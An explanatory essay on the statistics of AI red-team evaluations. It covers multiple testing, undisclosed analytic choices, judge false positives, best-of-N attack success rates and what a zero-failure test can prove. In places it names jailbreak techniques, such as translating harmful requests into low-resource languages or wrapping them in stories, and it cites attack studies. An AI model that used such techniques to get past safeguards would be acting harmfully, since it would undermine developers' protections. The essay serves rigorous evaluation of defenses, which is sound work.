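# Multiple testing and undisclosed analytic choices in red-team claims about AI model defenses

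## What a red-team claim says and the statistics needed to read it

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In AI, a red team tries to make a language model produce output its developer wants to prevent, such as working malware. Practitioners call a successful attempt a jailbreak. Some red teams only collect examples of bad behavior for the developer to fix, while others count how often their attacks succeed. Developers publish such counts before releasing a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them, as Kaur observed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

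Multiple testing makes these counts hard to interpret. Every statistical test has some chance of a false positive, so the more tests a team runs, the more likely it is to get at least one. Undisclosed analytic choices cause a similar problem that is harder to see. An analyst who decides which prompts to keep, or what counts as a success, after seeing the results can try many analyses that might produce a striking figure, and readers see only the one the analyst chose.

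### From request to percentage

In a hypothetical but typical test, a red team writes 100 harmful requests, each representing one attack goal. These requests in their original wording are called base prompts. The team alters each base prompt in 50 ways, such as translating it or placing it inside a story, to produce 5,000 transformed prompts. It then sends all 5,000 to one model protected by a defense.

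A defense is any measure a developer takes to stop a model from producing harmful output, such as safety training, a filter on inputs or outputs, or a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request). The same model can have different defenses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are one model with different levels of safeguards. An attack success rate measured on one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

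A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides which responses count as successful attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from the oracle criterion, the verdict that a precise definition of harmful output would give if applied perfectly. The judge only approximates that criterion. When it counts a harmless or useless response as a successful attack, the error is called a judge false positive.

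In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to Vicuna, a small open model. A keyword judge, which counts any response without certain refusal phrases as a successful attack, recorded success on all 50 requests. The researchers then read one selected response per request and found that 31 of the 50 merely translated the request back into English.

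Back in the invented test, suppose that the judge passes 150 of the 5,000 responses and that these belong to 40 of the 100 goals. Suppose also that the most effective single transformation works on 9 goals. The team could now report 3 percent, 9 percent or 40 percent from one set of records. The usual headline is 40 percent. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals counted as achieved under a stated rule for combining attempts, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name misleads, because it suggests a share of attacks. The rule behind the 40 percent is best-of-N scoring, which counts a goal as achieved if at least one of N attempts passes the judge:

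ASR = (goals with at least one judged success in N attempts) ÷ (all goals)

The chance of at least one success depends heavily on N, the number of attempts at a goal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p fixed at 1 percent, it rises from 1 percent for a single attempt to about 39 percent for 50 attempts and, in the illustration that Nguyen and colleagues use, about 60 percent for 90.

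All three percentages are correct, but each estimates a different estimand, the quantity a reported number is meant to measure. Choosing among them requires a threat model, a statement of what attackers want, what they know and what resources they have. Best-of-50 scoring fits an attacker who can retry easily, but fits poorly if the provider closes an account after two suspicious requests.

The invented team also fixed its 50 transformations in advance, whereas a determined attacker would study the refusals and adjust. An attack designed or tuned against the particular defense under test is called an adaptive attack, and it changes what counts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial means restarting the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

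Real tests can be much larger than this one. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a red team tested two Anthropic models with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 goals and hundreds of thousands of attempts.

### Four claims from one test

People use a test like this to support at least four different claims. Each has its own null hypothesis, the default statement that a statistical test can reject.

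| Claim | What observation would make it false | Natural null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| An attack exists that works | A qualified reader finds nothing harmful in any response that the judge passed | Every recorded success is a judge error |
| Attacks succeed at a certain rate | A fresh sample of goals, with the same attacks and scoring, gives a clearly different rate | The rate equals a reference value named beforehand, such as the rate for unaltered base prompts |
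| One defense is better than another | The gap vanishes or reverses when both defenses face the same goals, attacker effort and scoring | Both defenses let through the same share of goals |
| The defense is robust | One confirmed success within the threat model, if the claim is absolute; otherwise a success rate above a stated limit | The success rate is at or above the limit |

The existence claim, that a model can produce a harmful output, needs the least statistics. One genuine success proves it, however many attempts came before. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming as an "existence proof" but doubt many of the comparisons that researchers draw from it. The response offered as proof still needs a careful check. If a reader finds it harmless, that refutes only this piece of evidence, since some untried attack may still work. According to Kaur, if a procedure would yield a spurious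 but reproducible finding with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 1 percent. This probability has to cover the whole search, because picking the best of many responses also picks out the judge's mistakes.

Disputes over whether a jailbreak exists often concern the definition of success. SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after Anthropic launched it, and that the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak. More attempts cannot settle such a disagreement, though a written success criterion might.

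A rate claim is about more than the prompts the team tried. With 40 goals achieved out of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 30 to 50 percent. The 5,000 responses do not narrow it much, because the unit is the goal and there are only 100 goals. The interval also assumes that the judge makes no errors and that the goals represent some wider population, which a hand-picked list may not.

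Comparison claims also require both numbers to estimate the same kind of thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two attack methods with ASRs of 0.65 and 0.40. The larger first number describes what happened, but concluding that the first method is better requires an inference about attacks that nobody ran. That inference fails if one ASR comes from best-of-N scoring and the other from single attempts, much as a medical trial would fail if it compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Using the same judge is not sufficient either. In one of their constructed examples, two systems each truly fail on half of all goals and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the expected ASRs are 60 and 46 percent.

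Claims of equality are comparisons too. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called the model's overall performance on safeguards and harmlessness comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Finding no significant difference cannot establish that the two are comparable, since a small test can miss real differences. The tester would have to choose a margin and reject the null hypothesis that the models differ by more than that margin.

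The robustness claim covers attacks that the team never thought of, so its meaning depends on the threat model. A single successful attack disproves the claim that no attacker can succeed. A test can address a narrower claim, such as "an attacker with a day and a public account succeeds on fewer than 1 goal in 1,000." The null hypothesis is then that the attacker succeeds at least that often, so the burden of proof is on the defense.

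### P-values and the ways to be wrong

Suppose an old filter and a new one are tested on the same 100 goals. They give the same result on 90. Of the other 10, the old filter alone fails on nine and the new one alone fails on one. If neither filter is better (the null hypothesis), each of those 10 goals is like a fair coin toss, and 22 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes are split at least as unevenly as nine to one, in either direction. The p-value is therefore about 0.02. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test hold. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, a cut-off they should fix in advance.

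A p-value is calculated by assuming that only chance is at work, so it cannot also give the probability that this assumption is true. A p-value of 0.02 therefore does not mean there is a 2 percent chance that the filters are equally good, or that luck produced the result. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) reject both readings on behalf of the American Statistical Association in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. Such misreadings are very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced training misread statistical tests.

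A false positive here is a false report that a defense fails. A team that announces a broken filter based on those back-translated requests has produced one. A false negative is a missed failure. Kaur calculates that a model that gives harmful output on 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4 percent chance of passing a 520-prompt test with no harmful responses, if the prompts are independent trials.

Both terms have other uses. Anthropic uses "false positives" for harmless prompts blocked by the classifiers that guard Fable 5, which are errors by the defense rather than its tester. Statistics textbooks define a false positive as the rejection of a true null hypothesis. Under that definition, the two terms would swap meanings for a robustness claim, because the null hypothesis there is that the defense fails, and wrongly rejecting it means missing a failure. Defining both terms in relation to the defense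 keeps their meanings the same across all four claims.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Suppose a new defense halves the rate of harmful responses from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With 520 prompts per version, the size of the widely used AdvBench list, a test at the 0.05 level would detect the difference only 22.6 percent of the time, according to Kaur's simulation. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 3,679 prompts per version.

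Two further quantities describe sets of tests. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in the set. If a team tests 50 transformations separately against the plain wording, each at the 0.05 cut-off, and none is really better, the FWER is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent, for independent tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. If a screening method with an FDR of 10 percent flags 20 transformations as effective, typically about two of them are not. That is acceptable for a tester who plans to recheck every flagged item. The FWER is the better guide where a single false report would do serious harm. Correction procedures can hold either rate below a chosen level.

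### One test, many possible tests

These calculations assume that the results did not influence the choice of analysis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this among the hidden assumptions of every p-value. A p-value may be small because the null hypothesis is false, or only because someone selected the analysis for its small p-value.

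The obvious way to break the assumption is to run many tests and report the best. The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher can break it while running only one. They distinguish four procedures, where y is the data, T the test and φ the set of analytic choices, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare:

1. The researcher has only one possible test, T(y).
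2. The researcher chooses among possible tests before seeing the data, T(y; φ).
3. The researcher runs one test but would have run a different one on different data, T(y; φ(y)).
4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best, T(y; φ_best(y)).

The last of these is deliberate p-hacking, or fishing. Gelman and Loken believe that most researchers do not fish but make data-dependent choices in good faith. They give the example of a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when the questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since one can argue that men are more ideological. An effect only among women would also fit, since one can argue that women respond more to context. So would a difference between the sexes, even if neither group showed an effect alone. The researcher sees one data set, chooses an analysis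 based on it and computes one p-value, but each of the other analyses could also have produced a significant result.

An analyst comparing defenses in a red-team study has the same freedom. For example, a new filter might show no overall advantage over the old one but a clear advantage on cybersecurity prompts. The analyst could reasonably report the cybersecurity result because attackers care about that area, but would have had an equally good reason to report a gap in biology or fraud. If there are six such categories, the tests are independent, and the filters don't truly differ in any category, the chance that at least one category gives p below 0.05 is about 26 percent. This is true even if the analyst calculates only one p-value and isn't aware of having made a choice.

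Acting in good faith therefore doesn't answer the charge. Gelman and Loken came to regret using the words "fishing" and "p-hacking" because they imply that researchers did something they did not do, and because honest researchers who know they ran a single test can take false reassurance from them. This also limits what disclosure can achieve. According to Wasserstein and Lazar, readers need to know at least how many analyses the researchers conducted, which ones, and how they chose which to report. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but said this was not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on what the researchers would have done with other data. Readers of a complete log can find the tests a p-hacker ran and discarded, but not the tests an analyst would have run if the data had been different.

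Researchers can reply that they would have run the same analysis on any data. Gelman and Loken find this hard to believe without a plan fixed beforehand, particularly when similar studies in one field exclude different cases and compare different groups. A better reply is that researchers should report what they found, whether or not they expected it. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to this reply, but they say that the p-value then loses its usual meaning and the finding becomes exploratory, a reason to run a new test.

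As Gelman and Loken acknowledge, the argument has less force where effects are large and measurement is good. If an attack raises the number of achieved goals from 2 in 100 to 90, the increase will hold under most reasonable exclusion rules, but a fall from 12 to 7 may not. A bad judge can still produce a large effect, as when the keyword judge gave the translation attack on Vicuna a perfect score.

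## How testing many prompts produces false reports that a defense fails

Even an accurate judge raises false alarms if it reads enough responses. Suppose a team makes N attempts at one goal against a model that never produces harmful output, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction f of harmless responses. The judge gets each verdict right with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it gets all N right with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one judge false positive is:

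1 − (1 − f)^N

This is the best-of-N formula with the judge's error rate in place of the attack's success rate. With f at 1 percent, the chance of at least one false success is 39.5 percent for 50 attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, and 63 percent for 100. Under best-of-N scoring, a team making 100 attempts at each goal would expect to report an ASR of about 63 percent for a model that never failed. With 392 attempts per goal, the figure is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published attack, Generation Exploitation, that makes that many attempts by sampling eight responses under each of 49 model settings.

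The formula also shows how accurate a judge must be. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 percent per goal, the judge can wrongly count as harmful at most about 1 harmless response in 1,950 when N is 100, and 1 in 7,600 when N is 392. A small trial of the judge cannot establish rates that low. A judge with a 1 percent error rate has a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 300 harmless responses.

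Nguyen and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests, with the wording unchanged, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. With one response per request, none of their three automated judges recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, the keyword judge recorded success on every request, a trained classifier on 80 percent and a language model with written scoring criteria on 50 percent. The researchers also read the responses themselves, in what they call an informal check, and found success on about 42 percent of requests. Repetition therefore seems to have both exposed real failures and produced false reports of failure. If the informal reading is right, more than half of the keyword judge's successes were false.

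### When errors cluster

The 63 percent figure assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every goal. In practice it will err more often on some goals than on others. Suppose it wrongly counts 10 percent of the responses to 10 of the 100 goals as successes and makes no mistakes on the other 90. Its average error rate is still 1 percent. After 100 attempts per goal, nearly all of those 10 goals will have a false success and the other 90 will have none, so the ASR will be about 10 percent.

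Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, model cases where a judge's errors on the same item are partly correlated. Each item has its own error rate, which varies around the average, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same item. An average error rate of 1 percent over 100 attempts gives a false ASR of about 21 percent when ρ is 0.1 and 5 percent when ρ is 0.5. Correlation of this kind always lowers the false ASR, so for this judge it can be at most 63 percent, the rate when errors are independent.

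The correlation can be very high when a judge rereads the same text. Zhang and Martinez had seven open models judge ten times per item whether an answer matched a reference solution. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Verdicts on different responses to one goal should be less correlated, and the false ASR would then be between 5 and 63 percent.

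Clustering also makes errors harder to remove. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that a judge can give different verdicts on the same response, and proposes counting a success only if repeated verdicts all agree. This removes random errors, but the paper also treats any response that passes every time as genuinely harmful. That would be nearly true if the verdicts were independent, since five of them would cut a 1 percent error rate to 1 in 10 billion. With a correlation of 0.5, the rate falls only to about 1 in 500.

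Variation in success rates across goals also matters when the successes are real. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the Generation Exploitation setup on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses per goal under each setting. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20 percent under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many goals but raised it from almost zero to a small chance on others, and a small chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts. Two tests with the same single-attempt success rate can therefore have very different best-of-N results.

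### Equally safe models with different scores

Judge errors distort single-attempt scores too. If an attack truly succeeds with probability a, the expected ASR is:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here TPR is the judge's true positive rate, the share of real successes it passes, and FPR is its false positive rate, the share of failed attacks it passes. The formula explains how the judge in Chouldechova and colleagues' example can be 80 percent accurate on two equally safe systems, each with a at 50 percent, and still give them ASRs of 46 and 60 percent. Its rates must be as follows:

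| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

More data would make the false conclusion look more certain. With 1,000 goals per system, a 14-point gap is more than six standard errors, so system B would look less safe on any ordinary significance test. Such differences in error rates are plausible. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake on other models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of automated checks on model answers, found that stronger models more often produce wrong answers that pass a fixed check, and recommends remeasuring the checker's error rates whenever the model changes.

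A team that knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the observed ASR:

a = (observed ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models and estimates their error rates from responses that people have labeled. In the example, the correction gives 50 percent for both systems, but only if the team measures the judge's error rates separately on each. If the team uses the average rates for both, a TPR of 83 percent and an FPR of 23 percent, the corrected values are 38.3 and 61.7 percent, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using shared error rates can reverse a comparison. In a case study on biology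 questions, shared rates produced a confident estimate that the more accurate of two models was the less accurate one.

The correction also becomes unstable as the TPR and FPR approach each other, because it divides by the difference between them. Best-of-N scoring narrows that difference. If a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of failed attempts as successes, its false positive rate for a whole goal is 63 percent after 100 independent attempts. If it also never misses a real success, an observed ASR of 70 percent corresponds to a true ASR of about 18 percent. With only 100 goals, the 95 percent interval around that estimate runs from zero to about 43 percent.

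The problem remains even when the judge agrees well with human raters. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on uncorrected judge scores and found too many false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, the kind most ASRs use, better agreement reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

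Judged successes are also less trustworthy on goals where the attack rarely works. For example, a judge might have a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 1 percent. If an attack succeeds on 10 percent of attempts, 91 percent of the recorded successes are real. If it succeeds on 0.1 percent of attempts, only 8 percent of them are real. As a search goes on, the remaining goals are mostly difficult, so late successes are more suspect than early ones.

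In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programming, where models resampled code until it passed a set of tests. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder and to produce more wrong programs that passed the tests, and no amount of resampling could remove those errors. The same effect can change which attack looks best. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a best-of-N attack had the highest attack success rate before correction for judge false positives and the lowest afterwards.

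### Searching for transformations that work

Chance produces false findings even when the judge is perfect. Suppose a team tests 1,000 transformations, each against the unaltered wording, and calls one effective if its p-value is below 0.05. If 50 of them work and each test has a power of 0.8, the team will find about 40 of the 50. About 47 of the 950 that do nothing will also have p-values below 0.05, so more than half of the transformations the team reports as effective will be ones that do nothing.

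The share of findings that are false depends heavily on how many transformations really work, which the team does not know. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, about 6 percent of the findings would be false, but if only 5 worked, 93 percent would be. Readers who see only a list of transformations with p-values below 0.05 cannot tell these situations apart.

Real searches can do as badly as the invented one. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied searches in which one AI model looks for patterns in another's behavior. Existing methods without statistical safeguards often had false discovery rates between 40 and 95 percent.

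Reporting only the best transformation has a similar effect. In the invented test from the previous section, 50 transformations had an average success rate of 3 percent on 100 goals, and the best one worked on 9. If every transformation had a 3 percent chance on each goal, the probability that a particular one would work on 9 or more would be about 0.3 percent, but the probability that at least one of the 50 would do so would be about 15 percent. The result would therefore be surprising if the team had chosen that transformation beforehand, but not if the team picked it because it did best.

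Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied which kinds of prompt edits make a model better or worse at different reasoning tasks, which is much like studying which transformations help an attack. They ran 60 tests, combining features of the edits with groups of tasks. If no edit had any effect, about three tests would give p-values below 0.05 by chance. Eleven tests did, but only two remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. Both concerned tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Redundant information was associated with lower accuracy, and instructions to monitor one's own reasoning were associated with higher accuracy. Gong and Wen called these two results confirmatory and the other patterns exploratory, so that readers could see the other patterns without mistaking them for established findings.

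### Three corrections, step by step

Suppose a team tests ten transformations against the plain wording and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The table shows the cut-offs that three common corrections set at the 5 percent level.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
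| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, the team compares every p-value with 0.05 and rejects seven null hypotheses.

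The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, and compares every p-value with the result, 0.005. It rejects two of the ten null hypotheses. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate (FWER), the chance of at least one false rejection, at or below 5 percent. That chance cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests, and ten chances of 0.005 add up to 0.05.

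Holm's method controls the same error rate but relaxes the cut-off after each rejection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 10. If that p-value passes, nine hypotheses remain, so the next smallest is compared with 0.05 ÷ 9, the one after that with 0.05 ÷ 8, and so on until one fails. Here 0.001 and 0.004 pass, but 0.012 exceeds 0.05 ÷ 8 (about 0.0063), so the method rejects two hypotheses. Holm's method never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni's and sometimes rejects more.

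The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR). In the version given in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025), the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × 0.05 ÷ 10, and rejects that hypothesis and every one with a smaller p-value. In the table, the procedure rejects six hypotheses, because the sixth p-value (0.028) is below its cut-off of 0.030 while the seventh (0.045) is above its cut-off of 0.035. The procedure starts from the largest p-value, so it can reject a hypothesis whose own p-value misses its cut-off. If the fourth p-value were 0.0205, it would miss its cut-off of 0.020, but the procedure would still reject that hypothesis because the sixth p-value meets its own.

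A rough calculation shows why the cut-off rises with the rank. If the team rejected everything with a p-value up to 0.028, it would expect at most 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 false rejections, or 4.7 percent of the six rejections. Extending the list to 0.045 would allow 0.45 false rejections among seven, or 6.4 percent, which is over the limit. Researchers often report these percentages as adjusted p-values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of the preferences of language models, defines the adjusted value as the smallest such percentage at that rank or any later one. The 5 percent limit applies to the average over many sets of tests, so a particular set of six findings may contain more than 5 percent errors.

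Stricter control finds fewer of the transformations that work. If the tests in the search through 1,000 transformations are independent and the 50 real effects are equally large, Bonferroni's correction would find only about 5 of the 50, with almost no risk of a false finding. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5 percent would find about 14, with fewer than one false finding on average. At 10 percent it would find about 20, with two false findings. The uncorrected search finds 40, along with 47 false findings.

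### What the corrections assume

Transformations of one base prompt share a goal, a model and usually a judge, so their results tend to be correlated. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods remain valid under any kind of dependence, but they can become far too strict. If 50 transformations were near copies, they would amount to roughly one test, but Bonferroni's method would still divide the significance threshold by 50.

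Benjamini-Hochberg is valid when the tests are independent. Chen and colleagues note that it is also valid under a form of positive dependence called PRDS. Roughly, PRDS means that when the p-value for one true null hypothesis is smaller, the other p-values don't tend to be larger. Comparisons of many transformations with the same plain wording usually err in the same direction, because an unlucky run for the plain wording makes every transformation look better. Comparisons between transformations can err in opposite directions. If transformation B does unusually well by chance, B will look better than A, and C will look worse than B.

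Benjamini and Yekutieli devised a stricter version of the procedure for tests whose dependence is unknown. *False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (2020) describes the adjustment, which divides the 5 percent level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For ten tests the divisor is 2.93, and the stricter version rejects one of the ten hypotheses, while the ordinary version rejects six. According to *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020), the ordinary version already tends to be cautious under positive dependence, while methods that allow for any dependence lose considerable power. The ordinary version is therefore a reasonable choice when a team compares transformations with a shared baseline, but it is harder to justify when the team compares the transformations with each other.

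A team can also estimate from its own data how strongly its test results are correlated. Arawjo gives the example of eight models each tested with five prompts, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairwise comparisons. Bonferroni's cut-off would be 0.000064, which ignores the strong correlation between results from the same test items. The Romano-Wolf method resamples the data to account for such correlations. It performed well in Arawjo's simulations, and Arawjo recommends it for tests with at least 30 items.

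All these corrections assume that each p-value is valid on its own, which is false if the analyst has treated related observations as independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 verdicts from ten judge models on 100 pairs of responses. Treating the verdicts as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03 (a p-value of about 0.04), while grouping them by pair gave 1.52 (a p-value of about 0.13). A red team that counts responses when it should count goals makes the same mistake, and no correction applied afterwards can fix it.

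Judge errors can invalidate p-values too. If a transformation produces garbled text that the judge often passes, the p-value will be small because the judge's verdicts do differ between the two conditions. Benjamini-Hochberg is especially sensitive to such errors because every rejection loosens the cut-off for the rest. Chen and colleagues showed that someone who alters even one p-value can sometimes break the procedure's guarantee. In the example of ten tests, suppose judge errors turn the p-values of 0.20 and 0.45 into 0.001. The procedure now rejects nine hypotheses instead of six. Two of the three additions are the corrupted tests, and the third is the transformation at 0.045, whose data have not changed.

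### Why existence claims need confirmation and not correction

One genuine success proves that an attack exists, so there is no chance pattern to rule out here and no reason to correct for the number of attempts. The team can still be wrong about a success if the response is harmless or useless, or if it came from a different model or setup than they believed. They can catch these errors by having a qualified person confirm the output and by reproducing it.

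The human check has to be reliable enough for the number of responses it covers. If a team makes 10,000 attempts against a model that never fails and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the responses, about 100 harmless responses will reach the human reader. By the formula at the start of this section, a reader who wrongly confirms 1 percent of them has a 63 percent chance of confirming at least one. Requiring confirmation from a second, independent reader with the same error rate would reduce that chance to about 1 percent.

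Adding more judge models is a weaker safeguard than review by a person who knows the subject, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on a language task and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, even when all ten agreed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if they share blind spots.

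Researchers can guard against mistakes in the setup or the records by sending the same prompt to the same defended model again to reproduce the output. An attack that works on 1 percent of attempts needs about 300 repetitions for a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once more, so a few failed repetitions do not refute the original finding.

A report should state the number of attempts, even though that number calls for no correction, so that readers can compare it with the threat model. Most of the people the defense is meant to stop may be unable to make 10,000 attempts, but anyone can make five.

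A red team needs to correct for multiple testing when it claims more than that a failure exists. Madras and colleagues distinguish failure cases, which are single examples, from failure modes, which are patterns linking a kind of input to a kind of output. A confirmed harmful reply to a request in Zulu is a failure case. If the team claims that translation into Zulu weakens the defense, it is describing a failure mode. A list of examples cannot establish that claim, because the untranslated requests might get harmful replies just as often. Claims about rates and comparisons between defenses need the same correction.

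A team can often avoid a severe correction by separating the search from the test. It can search however it likes, choose one promising transformation, and test it on goals that played no part in the choice. The p-value from that test needs no correction for the search. If the team tests 20 candidates this way, it corrects for 20 tests, even if the search covered 1,000.

### Which tests to count together

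A correction also depends on which tests the team counts as one set, called a family. With six categories of harm and 50 transformations, a team has 300 possible tests. The Bonferroni cut-off is 0.00017 if all 300 form one family, 0.001 if each category is its own family, and 0.05 if the team names a single test beforehand.

The choice of family affects Benjamini-Hochberg in a less obvious way. Suppose the team adds ten transformations with p-values near 1 to the ten in the table. The procedure then rejects two hypotheses instead of six. If the team instead adds 30 old jailbreaks known to work, the cut-off for the p-value of 0.045 rises from 0.035 to 0.046, and that transformation becomes significant even though its own result hasn't changed. A team could do this innocently by including familiar attacks to check that its equipment works, so it should leave such checks out of the family.

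The family, meaning the set of tests corrected together, should depend on the claim. If any of the 300 tests could have produced the headline result, all 300 belong in one family, including the ones the report omits. If a team asks a separate question about each of the six categories and draws no conclusion across them, it can defend using six families. Gong and Wen put all 60 of their tests in one family because they were looking for any link between edits and tasks. *Incoherent Values?* corrects across all the tests on each model separately, which suits conclusions about individual models. That correction does not account for a reader picking the most striking result across all the models.

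A team correcting for multiple tests needs to count only those that could have supported the same claim, not every test it has ever run. Last year's test of a spam filter, for example, could not have supported this year's claim about jailbreaks. Correction is harder when the tests are spread across teams. If 20 groups test the same new defense at the 5 percent level and only those with a significant result publish, false reports are likely even though each group ran a single test. No group can correct for tests it does not know about, so a new test by someone else is a better safeguard.

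Naming the most important tests in advance keeps the family small without hiding any results. Suppose the team had declared three of its ten transformations to be the main ones, then obtained p-values of 0.004, 0.012 and 0.028 for them. Bonferroni's cut-off for three tests is about 0.017, so the team could reject the null hypothesis for the transformation at 0.012, which it could not do in a family of ten. It could still report the other seven as exploratory. This is legitimate only if the team chose the three before seeing the results. Choosing them after looking at all ten p-values is another data-dependent choice, and it makes the corrected p-values no more trustworthy than uncorrected ones.

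## Why finding no successful attack is weak evidence that a defense holds

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts against a defense and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 percent, the probability of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 1 percent. An attacker could still do damage at a much lower rate. At 0.1 percent, 74 percent of such tests would find no successful attack, yet an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

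When a large number of attempts n produces no success, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a red team, that means asking how many real successes the judge recognizes. If it recognizes only 80 percent, the bound after 300 recorded failures rises from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent.

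Some researchers already report the bound. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that manage computer networks, one defense allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios. The paper also gives an upper bound of 1.58 percent on the rate of unsafe actions and limits the finding to the attacks in its sample.

Finding no failures is better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur compares an unsafe model with a safer one that fails half as often. If the unsafe model fails on 1 percent of prompts, 520 prompts with no failures favor the safer model by about 14 to 1. If the unsafe model fails on 0.1 percent, the same result favors the safer model by only 1.3 to 1.

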